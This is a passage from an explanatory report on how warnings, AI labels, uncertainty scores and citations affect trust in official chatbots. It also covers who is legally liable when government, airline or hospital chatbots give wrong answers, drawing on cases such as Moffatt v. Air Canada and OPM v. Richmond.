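The uncritical user in the earlier example follows 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. If a warning makes this user ignore one answer in five at random, those shares fall to 76% and 72%, and calibrated trust drops from 5 points to 4. Out of 90 right and 10 wrong answers, the user follows 1.8 fewer wrong answers but also 17.1 fewer right ones, so the warning helps only if a wrong answer does more than 9.5 times as much harm as a right one does good.

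If the warning instead makes the same person check one answer in five, and checking always reveals the truth, they follow 96% of right answers and 72% of wrong ones. Calibrated trust rises to 24 points. Both versions of the warning prevent the same number of errors, but the only drawback of checking is the time it takes.

### Does it matter if people know it's an AI?

In a study reported in *AI talking science* (Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 1,059 German adults read the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, from either a chatbot called ChatAI or a scientist called Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt. The study took place in February 2024. On seven-point scales, participants rated the chatbot 5.11 for trustworthiness and the scientist 5.64. They rated the information 4.96 for credibility when it came from the chatbot and 5.38 from the scientist.

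The experiment measured opinions. All the information was correct, so the chatbot lost some trust that its answer deserved. Nobody read the text without a named source, so the comparison can't separate distrust of AI from respect for a professor.

Half of the participants saw the text appear gradually, as in a live chat, and the rest saw it all at once. The gradual version made both sources seem more objective and trustworthy. An official chatbot that shows its replies gradually may therefore gain some trust, even with an AI label.

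An AI label can't change much when people already know they are using an AI. A patient who opens something called PatientGPT is unlikely to think a nurse is replying. Designers found three mistaken beliefs among users of GOV.UK Chat, and none was about whether it was an AI.

### Do general warnings work?

Greussing and colleagues' other experiment, from October 2023, tested a disclaimer on 508 German adults. Everyone read a conversation in which ChatAI answered questions about the same sunscreen. Half also read the disclaimer, which said that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality.

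The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot (an estimated reduction of about 0.14 standard deviations) or how credible they found its information (about 0.12). The disclaimer slightly lowered perceived objectivity, but by less than the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's ratings were far more strongly related to their existing attitudes to chatbots than to the disclaimer.

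Many participants may not have taken in the disclaimer. About 55% failed a question on what the study had told them about the chatbot's data, but excluding those participants still didn't produce a significant effect. The researchers also suggest that the wording was too generic.

This experiment again measured opinions of correct information, so it isn't clear that the disclaimer failed. A good warning would reduce trust in wrong answers without reducing trust in correct ones. Hannig and colleagues cite research suggesting that warnings about false information can help people detect more hallucinations.

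A small exploratory study illustrates why it's unwise to ask people whether a warning influenced them. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short paragraphs of advice with a disclaimer in small print, in bold, in a banner or not at all. The presentation made no significant difference to the influence people reported. Even when there was no disclaimer, they rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one. Some participants said a disclaimer made the AI seem honest, and so more trustworthy. A government's warning could have the same effect, but this study is too small to show how often that happens.

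### A reminder to verify

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured behaviour separately for good and bad advice. They gave 400 Americans two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and two photographs of jars of beans or sweets to count by eye. Participants answered, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers counted only cases where the first answer differed from the advice.

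Every piece of advice shown to one group came with the same reminder, which began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Another group saw the advice with the model's less certain words highlighted. In the table, advice on the jars counts as followed if the person moved more than halfway towards the suggested number, and as right if it would have improved their estimate.

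| Task | Message | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | None | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Logic | Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Logic | Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Jars | None | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| Jars | Reminder to verify | 74% | 53% | 21 points |
| Jars | Uncertain words highlighted | 80% | 58% | 22 points |

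On the logic questions, the reminder worked as a warning should, because people followed less of the wrong advice and no less of the right advice. On the jars, they followed somewhat less of both, much like the user who ignores answers at random, but none of the differences in that part of the table is statistically significant.

The encouraging result is fragile. It rests on two questions, and the test comparing how people followed right and wrong advice gave p = 0.04. Bo and colleagues tested three methods on two tasks with several measures, so one result of that strength could be due to chance. They also expect that people who see the same reminder for months may learn to ignore it.

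The study also asked participants not to look anything up, so the reminder could only make them think again. Rethinking can reveal a flaw in a logical argument but not an out-of-date income threshold. For an official chatbot, a reminder probably has to come with an easy way to check the answer. Participants had already answered the question themselves before they saw the advice, which most people who ask about a benefit haven't done.

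### Can the chatbot say when it's unsure?

Uncertainty labels could save people a lot of checking. Suppose that 10 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong and that it marks 20 as uncertain, including 7 of the wrong ones. A user who checks only those 20 finds 7 errors, while one who checks 20 at random finds 2 on average. But if the model is overconfident and only 2 of the 20 marked answers are wrong, the labels are no better than chance. They may then do harm by leading the user to assume that the other 80 answers are safe when 8 of them are wrong.

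In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested how such labels affect opinions. They showed each of 5,151 American AI users one answer, either right or wrong, about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which was unrelated to whether the answer was correct.

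People rated the accuracy of answers labeled high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and answers labeled low confidence at 3.62. In the same analysis, right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so an arbitrary label affected ratings as much as correctness did. Both effects were small, and the label's effect did not detectably differ between right and wrong answers. The labels stopped affecting trust once the researchers revealed which answers were right, but few users of an official chatbot learn which of its answers are right.

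People also interpret confidence scores differently. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users before the experiment. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. If a hospital's chatbot displayed "85% confident", patients could easily assume the hospital had done the checking.

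Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how uncertainty scores affect people's behaviour. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty scores, and the others saw a score for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word.

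| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31 points |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 22 points |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30 points |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31 points |

None of the formats improved people's accuracy. The scores for each step also reduced checking. People who saw them opened links for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. The diagram of steps probably made it seem that the checking had already been done. One participant said there was no need to verify because the tool had summarised all the key information.

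These scores came from GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, and the researchers deliberately kept overconfident scores. Newer models' scores may better predict when their answers are wrong. An institution could check this by comparing its chatbot's scores with expert grades before showing the scores to the public.

The wording of a warning also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

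### Do people open the sources?

Links are the most promising of the four messages because they let people find the right answer as well as doubt the wrong one. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans eight factual questions with answers from an invented AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, and half came with three links. The researchers recorded each participant's final choice and whether they opened a link.

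When answers came with an explanation, as an official chatbot's usually do, links lowered the share of wrong answers that people followed from 82.8% to 76.9%. The share of right answers they followed rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.9%. The effect was larger for one-sentence answers, where links lowered the first share from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised the second from 67.2% to 73.4%. (People followed so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

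But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people followed it 63% of the time if they opened a link, 76% if they had links but didn't open one, and about 81% if there were no links. People who open links may already be more careful, so the links may not account for the whole difference. Most of those who opened one still ended up with the wrong answer, although the linked pages were generally accurate and relevant.

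Links can also reassure people who don't read them. Several of Kim's participants said that links alone made an answer more credible. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they give an answer little support. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), only 83 of 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. Some citations were random, and people who checked those trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. Irrelevant citations can therefore mislead people who don't check them.

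An institution could make checking easier by showing the relevant passage beside each claim, which the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred to a bare link. If the chatbot gave a wrong fee, the user could see the right one in the passage. But if it left out a condition, the passages could make things worse, because every claim in the answer would be supported and the user would have even less reason to open the page. For benefits and tax, the chatbot might do better to link to the full list of conditions and tell the user to read it.

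None of these experiments put an institution's name on the chatbot, and the UK trial that tested a warning on government web pages included no wrong answers. It remains unknown whether a warning works better or worse under an official emblem.

### What the law requires

Most disclosure laws require only that people be told they are dealing with an AI. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has imposed this duty since 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) notes that the amendments left the chatbot rule in place.

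California's AB 3030 has applied to clinical messages from health providers since January 2025. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has applied since January 2026 and has separate rules for government agencies and health providers.

| Rule | Who must give the notice | What people must learn | When | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | The system's provider | They are dealing with an AI | By the first interaction | Cases where this is obvious |
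| California, AB 3030 | Health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices | AI wrote the message, and how to reach a person | Throughout an online chat | Messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed |
| Texas, agencies | Government agencies | They are dealing with an AI | Before or during the interaction | None for obvious cases |
| Texas, health care | The provider of the service or treatment | The service or treatment involves AI | By the date it begins | Emergencies, where notice can come later |

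Under the EU act, an organisation that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name can count as the provider. A hospital that puts its name on a chatbot may therefore have to label it, even if another company built it.

California's AB 3030 requires the most useful notice of the four, because it tells patients how to reach a person. When Sutter Health's chatbot explains a test result, for example, the patient should see throughout the chat that an AI wrote the explanation and how to contact a person. The law doesn't cover administrative messages, such as those about appointments or bills.

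The exemption for messages that a clinician has reviewed is sensible if the review is thorough, because the patient then has good reason to trust the message as the clinician's own. But doctors can miss an AI's errors, as the trial in Pakistan showed, and the law sets no standard for how carefully they must read. A clinician who skims 50 drafts in an hour could send a patient a wrong answer with no sign that an AI wrote it. Patients would be better off with a notice that says an AI drafted the message and names the clinician who approved it.

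The Texas rule for health providers could have little effect on what patients do. A provider could apparently meet the deadline with a sentence in the paperwork for a first appointment, and a patient who asks the chatbot about chest pain months later may not remember it.

None of these rules requires an institution to tell the public how often its chatbot is wrong. The EU's postponed rules come closest, since they will require the makers of high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy in its instructions. But those instructions are for the organisations that use the systems, and many chatbots that only give information may not count as high-risk.

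Lawmakers still have reasons to start with the AI label, though it would be a mistake to treat it as protection against wrong answers. People arguably have a right to know what they are talking to, even if it doesn't change what they do. An inspector can also verify a label in a minute. A duty to display uncertainty scores would be much harder to enforce, and on the evidence so far, it could lead people to check answers less.

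### What institutions could publish instead

An institution could tell people much more about a chatbot's accuracy than any of these laws require. Four kinds of information seem most useful, though none of the experiments above tested them.

**Error rates by topic.** A warning that varies by topic can direct people's checking to where the chatbot is weak, which a single average can't do. To estimate a 20% error rate to within about 5 points, experts would have to grade

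1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 246

answers. Twenty topics would take about 5,000, which is affordable for a national government but probably not for a small hospital. The institution should also separate false statements from missing conditions, and minor errors from harmful ones. Otherwise a chatbot could improve its score by fixing only the harmless mistakes.

A label that names the model's developer tells people that the institution didn't build the model, and it lets researchers connect faults they find in one chatbot with others that use the same model. It does little to help an ordinary user judge accuracy. Some people may trust the developer's name instead of the institution's, and others may distrust it for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as their opinion of Elon Musk when they learn that America.gov uses Grok.

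The institution could publish **the date and scope of its testing**, so that users and journalists could see whether it had tested the current version, and on which questions. A good trial supported Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot, but it tested a version without generative AI. A notice with the dates of the last test and the last model update would have shown that the newer version was untested. This is the easiest of the four to provide, since the institution should already have the information.

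A chatbot's operator could publish corrections, as newspapers do. Each entry would give the wrong answer, the correct one and the dates between which people might have seen the mistake. Few people would read the list, so the institution should also message those who had asked about the subject, if they use an app with an account and have agreed to be contacted. This would give them feedback that people usually don't get when a chatbot misleads them. However, an institution that looks for errors and publishes them will seem less reliable than one that doesn't look. A law requiring every institution to keep such a record would reduce this disadvantage.

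### A notice that says where the chatbot is weak

Most users won't read a table of error rates, so the chatbot should show the relevant figure when someone asks about a weak topic. Suppose that experts graded 250 of a government chatbot's answers about tax on gifts in September 2026 and found faults in 50, mostly missing exceptions. When someone asks whether they can give a house to a relative without paying tax, the chatbot could show this above its answer:

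> **Check this before you act.** In our September 2026 test, 1 in 5 of this chatbot's answers about tax on gifts was wrong or incomplete, most often because it left out exceptions. Read the full rules on capital gains tax, or call the tax helpline, before you give anything away.

The notice explains how often the chatbot fails on this subject, what kind of mistake to look for, what to do about it, and when a mistake would have serious consequences. It avoids the word "confidence", which people interpret in different ways. The figure of 1 in 5 is based on answers that experts graded, so it doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

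To see the benefit of targeting, suppose the notice raises the share of people who check from 20% to 60%, and that checking catches three-quarters of errors. Out of 100 answers about tax on gifts, 20 are wrong, and the 40 extra checks catch

20 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 6

more of them. If the same notice appeared on 100 answers about passports, of which 2 are wrong, 40 extra checks would catch only 0.6. People would have to make ten times as many checks to catch each error, and many would probably stop reading the notice.

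A candid notice about a weak topic such as tax could make users trust the chatbot more on everything else, because they may assume that the government has vouched for every answer without a notice. To check this, an institution could randomly assign users of a test version to this notice, a general warning or no warning, and record which right and wrong answers each group followed, both on the weak topics and on the others.

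## Can a citizen hold a government to what its chatbot said?

A notice that a chatbot's answer may be wrong doesn't settle who pays if people follow the answer anyway. When an airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger in Canada, the airline had to pay. A government in the same position might owe nothing, even if people trusted its chatbot more than the airline's.

### What Air Canada had to pay

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page where the airline said they couldn't. Moffatt paid about 1,640 Canadian dollars for flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then asked for a partial refund. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading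 words", but Moffatt didn't get the refund.

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the dispute as one about negligent misrepresentation, meaning a false or misleading statement made without reasonable care. Moffatt had to prove five things, and Rivers accepted all of them:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling them a service.
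2. The chatbot's statement was misleading.
3. The airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result, since they would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also said the correct rule was on another page. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

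That reply matters for official chatbots, which usually carry a warning to do this kind of checking. But the decision doesn't mention any warning on Air Canada's chatbot. If there had been one telling Moffatt to read the linked page before booking, he would have had a harder time showing that it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot's answer.

Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees. (His sums contain two slips of $10, both in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been $670.88.)

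This is a small-claims ruling from British Columbia, and it binds no other court. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. In an email to fellow legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The airline also relied on contract terms without supplying a copy, so a better-prepared company might have done better.

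A later German ruling also rejected the argument that a company's chatbot is a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), though the ruling was open to appeal. The law firm knew of no similar US decision by June 2026. California now bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. That rules out a defence like Air Canada's, but a government has stronger ones, which don't depend on treating the chatbot as a separate person.

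### Why the same claim can fail against a government

Someone who loses out after following official advice might try to use estoppel, a rule that stops one party from going back on a statement if another party has reasonably relied on it and would be harmed by the change. US courts apply the rule to private parties but have long refused to apply it in the same way to the federal government.

The leading case began with a mistake a chatbot could easily make. Charles Richmond, a Navy welder in San Diego, retired in 1981 because of poor eyesight and received a disability annuity. He could take other work, but he would lose the annuity if he earned at least 80% of his old job's current pay two years in a row. In 1982, Congress reduced this to one year.

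Richmond drove a school bus part-time, and in 1986 he had a chance to work overtime. He asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist described the old two-year rule and gave him an official form that also stated it. Richmond earned $19,936 that year, which was over the limit, and lost six months of payments worth $3,993.

An appeals court decided that the government had to pay Richmond. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed. The majority relied on a clause in the Constitution that lets money leave the Treasury only as a statute allows. The statute denied Richmond the annuity for those six months, so no court could order the payment, however bad the advice had been. Justice Stevens agreed that Richmond should lose but rejected this reasoning. He argued that Congress had already set aside money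 for the annuity programme and that a mistaken payment would still come out of that money.

The ruling covers claims for public money. The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether estoppel could ever succeed in other cases, such as a challenge to a fine. Justice White's separate opinion gives some reason to think it could, because he saw a great difference between stopping the government from using a discretionary power and ordering it to break a statute. Someone fined after following a chatbot's answer may therefore have a slightly better case than someone who lost a benefit, but the case would still be weak.

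A claim like Moffatt's against a US federal agency would fail for another reason. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for some wrongs by its employees, but it excludes misrepresentation, whether negligent or intentional. Moffatt won by proving negligent misrepresentation, a claim the Act would bar even if the agency's chatbot had given a wrong answer.

These are federal rules, and claims against a city such as New York depend largely on state law. The federal rules still affect ordinary disputes. For example, OPM, the agency Richmond sued, later cited his case when it considered a federal employee's claim over annual leave.

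### What does a disclaimer do in Britain?

British courts can sometimes hold a public body to what it said, through a doctrine called legitimate expectation. In 1999, the Court of Appeal held a health authority to its promise that Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman, could live in a particular care home for as long as she chose.

In *MFK Underwriting*, a tax case from 1989, the High Court said that people could rely on an official statement only if it was "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". Taxpayers who wanted to rely on an answer about their own affairs also had to disclose all the relevant facts, make clear that they wanted a fully considered ruling, and explain how they meant to use it.

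GOV.UK Chat's answers would probably fail this test. The app's warning about mistakes looks very much like a relevant qualification. Even without the warning, someone who types one sentence about giving a house to their sister hasn't disclosed all the facts or asked for a considered ruling. The government advertised the chatbot as reliable, but general praise for a service isn't a promise about one person's tax.

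A warning can protect the government in court even if it doesn't change what users do. If two people follow the same wrong answer and only one noticed the warning, neither is likely to have a legitimate expectation, because the test depends mainly on what the government said. Officials who write a warning may care more about this protection than about whether users understand the warning.

A public body also generally can't be bound to do something the law forbids, so a wrong answer about a tax threshold can't change the threshold. Another obstacle is that the Government Digital Service runs the chatbot on behalf of the whole government, so the tax authority could say that it never gave the answer. Similarly, an appeals board rejected Richmond's claim partly because the advice had come from the Navy and not from the agency that paid the annuity, even though that agency had published the outdated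 form.

LITRG, the tax guidance group that found mistakes in GOV.UK Chat's answers, tells users that responsibility for following the tax rules stays with them.

As of December 2026, no court appears to have published a ruling on whether a government must stand by its chatbot's answer, though a minor tribunal's decision would be easy to miss. People may still have lost money, since most losses would be too small to justify a lawsuit and many people would have no copy of the answer.

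### Approved answers can still mislead

Having officials write every answer in advance doesn't fully avoid the problem. For *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) studied US federal agencies' automated tools for explaining the law and interviewed officials who worked on them. Agency staff had written or approved the answers, so the tools couldn't hallucinate. But the answers often made complicated law look simple, and were sometimes misleading as a result.

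Two of their examples come from the Interactive Tax Assistant, a tool on the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) website that asks set questions and then gives an answer. The third comes from Emma, the immigration service's chatbot, which had answered more than 35 million queries.

| Question | Official answer | What the answer left out |
|---|---|---|
| Can a car salesman who wants to become a manager deduct the cost of an MBA? | Yes | The IRS has challenged such deductions in court, winning some cases and losing others |
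| Is a swimmer's university scholarship taxable if she has to compete and help with fundraising? | Yes | An IRS ruling from 1977 treats athletic scholarships as tax-free if the university doesn't cancel them when a student can't take part |
| Can a permanent resident leave the US for eight months? | Trips of under a year usually don't affect permanent resident status | An absence of more than six months can interrupt the residence required for citizenship |

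Only the salesman risks a penalty. The assistant's answer doesn't bind the IRS if it audits him. He may not be able to use the answer to avoid a penalty for negligence, because one of the main defences requires him to have relied on a source from an official list that doesn't include the assistant.

If the swimmer's parents follow the answer, they may pay tax they don't owe, but nobody will fine them or tell them about the mistake. The traveller's answer was true but covered only her permanent residence, not citizenship, so she would gain nothing even if the law bound the immigration service to it. Many of GOV.UK Chat's inaccuracies also come from leaving out a condition, so a right to rely on what the chatbot said would often be no help.

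Officials were more confident in these tools than the examples justify. One told Blank and Osofsky that the content could never be inaccurate, because the agency had approved all of it. Another said that the tool only gave information and that people relied on the agency's guidance only once they filled in a form. The same official acknowledged that the agency gave users no general disclaimer explaining this. When the IRS invites people to ask tax questions, it presumably expects them to act on the answers.

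The people who most need these answers are also the least able to spot mistakes in them. UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* notes that they often can't afford a lawyer or a tax preparer. A wealthier taxpayer can pay an adviser to check the rules, and may be able to use that advice as a defence.

### What the Administrative Conference recommended

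The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that suggests improvements to how agencies work, commissioned part of this research. In June 2022 it published 20 recommendations, in ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022). The last three deal with reliance:

- Agencies should let users obtain a written record of the conversation, with the date and time.
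- Agencies should consider when reliance in good faith on a tool's answer should protect someone from a penalty, and announce their position prominently.
- An agency that claims the right to depart from an answer should say so prominently, including in the written record.

These steps are modest, and agencies don't have to follow them. An agency could comply with the second by considering the idea and rejecting it. The third could make users worse off in a dispute, because their best evidence would come with a statement that it doesn't count. Still, telling people this before they act is fairer than telling them after they've been fined.

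Blank and Osofsky would go further. If a tool gives everyone the same information, they would let people hold the agency to that information unless it conflicts with the law. If the answer depends on details the user supplies, it wouldn't bind the agency but could protect the user from a penalty. They worry that people would otherwise enter false details to get the answer they want. For example, a taxpayer might ask about deducting the cost of equipment while ignoring the condition that the equipment be for a business.

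Newer chatbots don't fit this distinction well. GOV.UK Chat's answer can depend on how someone words the question, even if they give no personal details. Most of its answers would probably fall into the second group, so under this proposal they could protect people from penalties but wouldn't bind the government.

### A shop owner's fine under five rules

Suppose that a shop owner asks a city's chatbot whether the shop can stop accepting cash. The chatbot says yes, as MyCity's did, although local law requires shops to take cash. The owner spends $600 on tills that accept only cards. Three months later, an inspector issues a $1,000 fine. (The amounts are invented.)

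| Rule | The $1,000 fine | The $600 tills | Can the shop keep refusing cash? | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Owner pays | Owner bears the cost | No | $1,600 |
| Saved transcript only | Owner pays, unless the city is lenient | Owner bears the cost | No | $600 to $1,600 |
| Good-faith protection from penalties | City drops it | Owner bears the cost | No | $600 |
| Full compensation | Owner pays, then city refunds it | City refunds the cost | No | $0 |
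| Binding answer | City can't impose it | Owner can keep using them | Yes, until the city corrects the answer | $0 |

**A binding answer** is best for the owner but worst for everyone else. Customers without bank cards still can't shop there, although the law exists to protect them. A competitor who never asked the chatbot still has to accept cash. The city could end this by correcting the answer, but would first have to find the mistake. Blank and Osofsky's narrower version wouldn't help this owner, because the answer conflicts with the law.

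The problem is worse when the answer concerns someone else's money. If a city's chatbot wrongly says that an employer can take a share of workers' tips, making that answer binding would leave the workers paying for the city's mistake. The city may reasonably waive its own fine, but the employer should still have to repay the workers.

**Protection from penalties** avoids this. The shop has to start accepting cash, and an employer who took tips would have to return them. Neither pays a fine for following the city chatbot's advice, though the owner still loses the $600.

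The protection would mean little if a general disclaimer could defeat it. MyCity's notice told users to double-check every answer, so the city could argue that it was unreasonable to rely on any answer without checking it. A workable rule would let the city refuse protection only if it had warned about the particular subject, or if the owner knew or had good reason to suspect that the answer was wrong.

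Protecting people from fines gives them less reason to check the chatbot's answer. At 90% accuracy, acting without checking is worthwhile if the possible harm is less than nine times the benefit. Without protection, the owner risks $1,600, so going cashless without checking is worthwhile only if it would save more than about $178. Protection lowers the risk to $600 and the threshold to about $67, so some owners would act on an answer they would otherwise have checked. This is a reason to keep the other losses with the owner, at least when checking would have been easy.

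**Compensation** is the remedy closest to what Moffatt won, and it could also help people who lost a benefit rather than paid a fine. In Britain, someone misled by a government department can already complain to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who can recommend compensation but can't order it. In the US, Congress sometimes passes a law for particular people, as it did for servicemen who had joined the wrong retirement plan because of bad official advice. A shop owner fined $1,000 would be unlikely to get such a law passed.

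**A saved transcript** gives the owner no new rights, but the other remedies depend on it. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, but the shop owner may have no record, and the chatbot could answer differently if asked again. LITRG advises users of GOV.UK Chat to take screenshots. However, people can fake those, and someone who trusts an answer is unlikely to think of saving it. A dated copy from the city would be better evidence for both sides.

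The record should include the whole conversation, to show whether the owner mentioned the relevant facts or kept rewording the question until the chatbot said yes. Blank and Osofsky suggest that agencies might require a name and date of birth before issuing a record, but identifying users could deter people who don't want officials to know what they asked. An anonymous code that the user keeps might serve the same purpose.

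### Would governments stop giving answers?

Much of the case against stronger rights comes from the Richmond ruling. The U.S. Supreme Court feared that officials who disliked a limit on benefits could tell people it didn't apply, and that estoppel would then give their advice the force of law. With a chatbot, an outdated page or a badly worded instruction could unintentionally give thousands of people a benefit that the legislature had abolished.

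This objection is strong against binding answers but much weaker against the other remedies. Neither dropping a fine nor paying compensation changes the rule the owner broke. Compensation does spend public money, so a legislature would have to approve the scheme and could limit it.

The court also expected endless lawsuits and an unpredictable cost. A rough estimate for GOV.UK Chat shows why a government might worry. In the earlier illustration, 300 of 15,000 answers led someone to act on a mistake. If each of those people lost an average of £200 (also an invented figure), full compensation would cost

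300 × £200 = £60,000

or £4 for every question asked. That could be more than the chatbot saves. If the share of faulty answers fell from 10% to 2% and nothing else changed, the cost would fall to 80p per question. A government that had to pay would therefore have a good reason to improve its chatbot, or to stop it from answering questions about its weakest subjects. It could also limit the cost by capping payments and excluding losses that the user could easily have avoided.

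Protection from penalties would be much cheaper. The government would lose only the fines it would otherwise collect from people who followed its advice, plus the cost of deciding who qualifies. Some people would falsely claim to have relied on the chatbot, but a dated transcript would make such claims easy to reject.

The most serious worry is that agencies would respond by giving less advice. The court thought this would hurt poorer people most, because they can least afford a private adviser. The worry is reasonable, especially for binding answers. A cautious agency might replace a useful chatbot with a page of links, and the 90 people in 100 who would have got a good answer would no longer get one.

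But people with little money also suffer most from wrong answers that they can't challenge. If an agency won't stand behind its chatbot's answers on a subject, even by dropping a fine for someone who relied on them, the chatbot should perhaps not answer questions about it. The agency could send people to the relevant page or to a member of staff instead, and keep the chatbot for everything else.

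There is also some evidence that agencies keep giving advice even when the law gives people limited protection against bad advice. In 1989, Congress passed a law to help people who had failed to apply for Social Security benefits because staff had misinformed them. It treats them as having applied on the day they received the bad advice, or on the day they became eligible if that was later. The Social Security Administration didn't stop advising the public, and by 2022 ACUS listed it among the agencies that had recently tried or adopted automated tools. The law may not cover those tools, however, because it applies to misinformation from an "officer or employee" of the agency, and a chatbot is neither. To give people the same protection when they ask a chatbot, Congress will probably have to add automated tools to the law's wording.

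## Who is liable when a hospital's chatbot misleads a patient?

Suppose a 55-year-old man opens his hospital's app on a Friday evening and writes that his chest has felt tight since he lifted some boxes. The chatbot replies, under the hospital's logo, that he has probably strained a muscle, and offers him an appointment on Monday. That night he has a heart attack that permanently damages his heart. If a federal chatbot had misled him about a benefit, he would probably have no claim. He has a better chance against a private American hospital, because courts have long made hospitals pay for some mistakes by people who only appear to work for them.

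### What the patient has to prove

To win a negligence claim, he generally has to prove four things.

| What he must prove | His argument | The hospital's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Duty: the hospital owed him reasonable care | He is its patient and asked about his own symptoms | The chatbot gives information, and no clinician was treating him |
| Breach: the hospital fell short of that care | Chest tightness needs urgent assessment | He left out a symptom, and the chatbot had done well in tests |
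| Causation: the failure led to the harm | He would have gone to the emergency room if told to | He would have stayed at home anyway |
| Damage: he suffered a loss | His heart is permanently weaker | Some of the damage was already there |

Breach is hard to judge because nobody has settled what to compare a chatbot with. A doctor's care is usually compared with the care a reasonable practitioner in the same specialty would give, according to NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation from an American malpractice insurance provider. If a court compares the chatbot with a triage nurse, this one reply could be a breach even if 99 in 100 of its replies about chest pain are right. If the court instead compares the hospital with a careful hospital choosing software, the man has to show that the hospital should have known about the fault.

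Causation may be just as hard to prove. Suppose there was a 70% chance that he would have obeyed an instruction to go to the emergency room, and a 70% chance that treatment that evening would have prevented the damage. Each is more likely than not, but the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. He could therefore win if the jury considers the steps separately, but not if it multiplies the probabilities.

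As of early December 2026, no news outlet appears to have reported a lawsuit or settlement over a hospital's own chatbot, though there could have been a confidential settlement. The closest cases are against OpenAI. In July, Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a nearly fatal blood clot in his lungs. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded that its chatbot isn't intended to replace medical professionals. A hospital would find that harder to argue, because it employs medical professionals and offers the chatbot as a way to reach them.

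### Doctors who only seem to work for the hospital

The leading Illinois case also began with chest pain. In April 1981, Jack Gilbert felt pain in his chest and left arm while lifting weights, and an ambulance took him to Sycamore Municipal Hospital. Dr Irving Frank ran tests, found no sign of heart disease, prescribed pain medication and sent him home. Gilbert died of a heart attack that evening.

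The hospital argued that it wasn't responsible for Frank, who was an independent contractor. It paid him no salary, and he set his own fees and billed patients separately. Two lower courts agreed. In the Illinois Supreme Court's *Gilbert v. Sycamore Municipal Hospital* (1993), the justices reversed those decisions and let the claim proceed under the doctrine of apparent authority. Under this doctrine, an organisation answers for someone it appears to have authorised, whatever their private arrangement. A patient has to show that:

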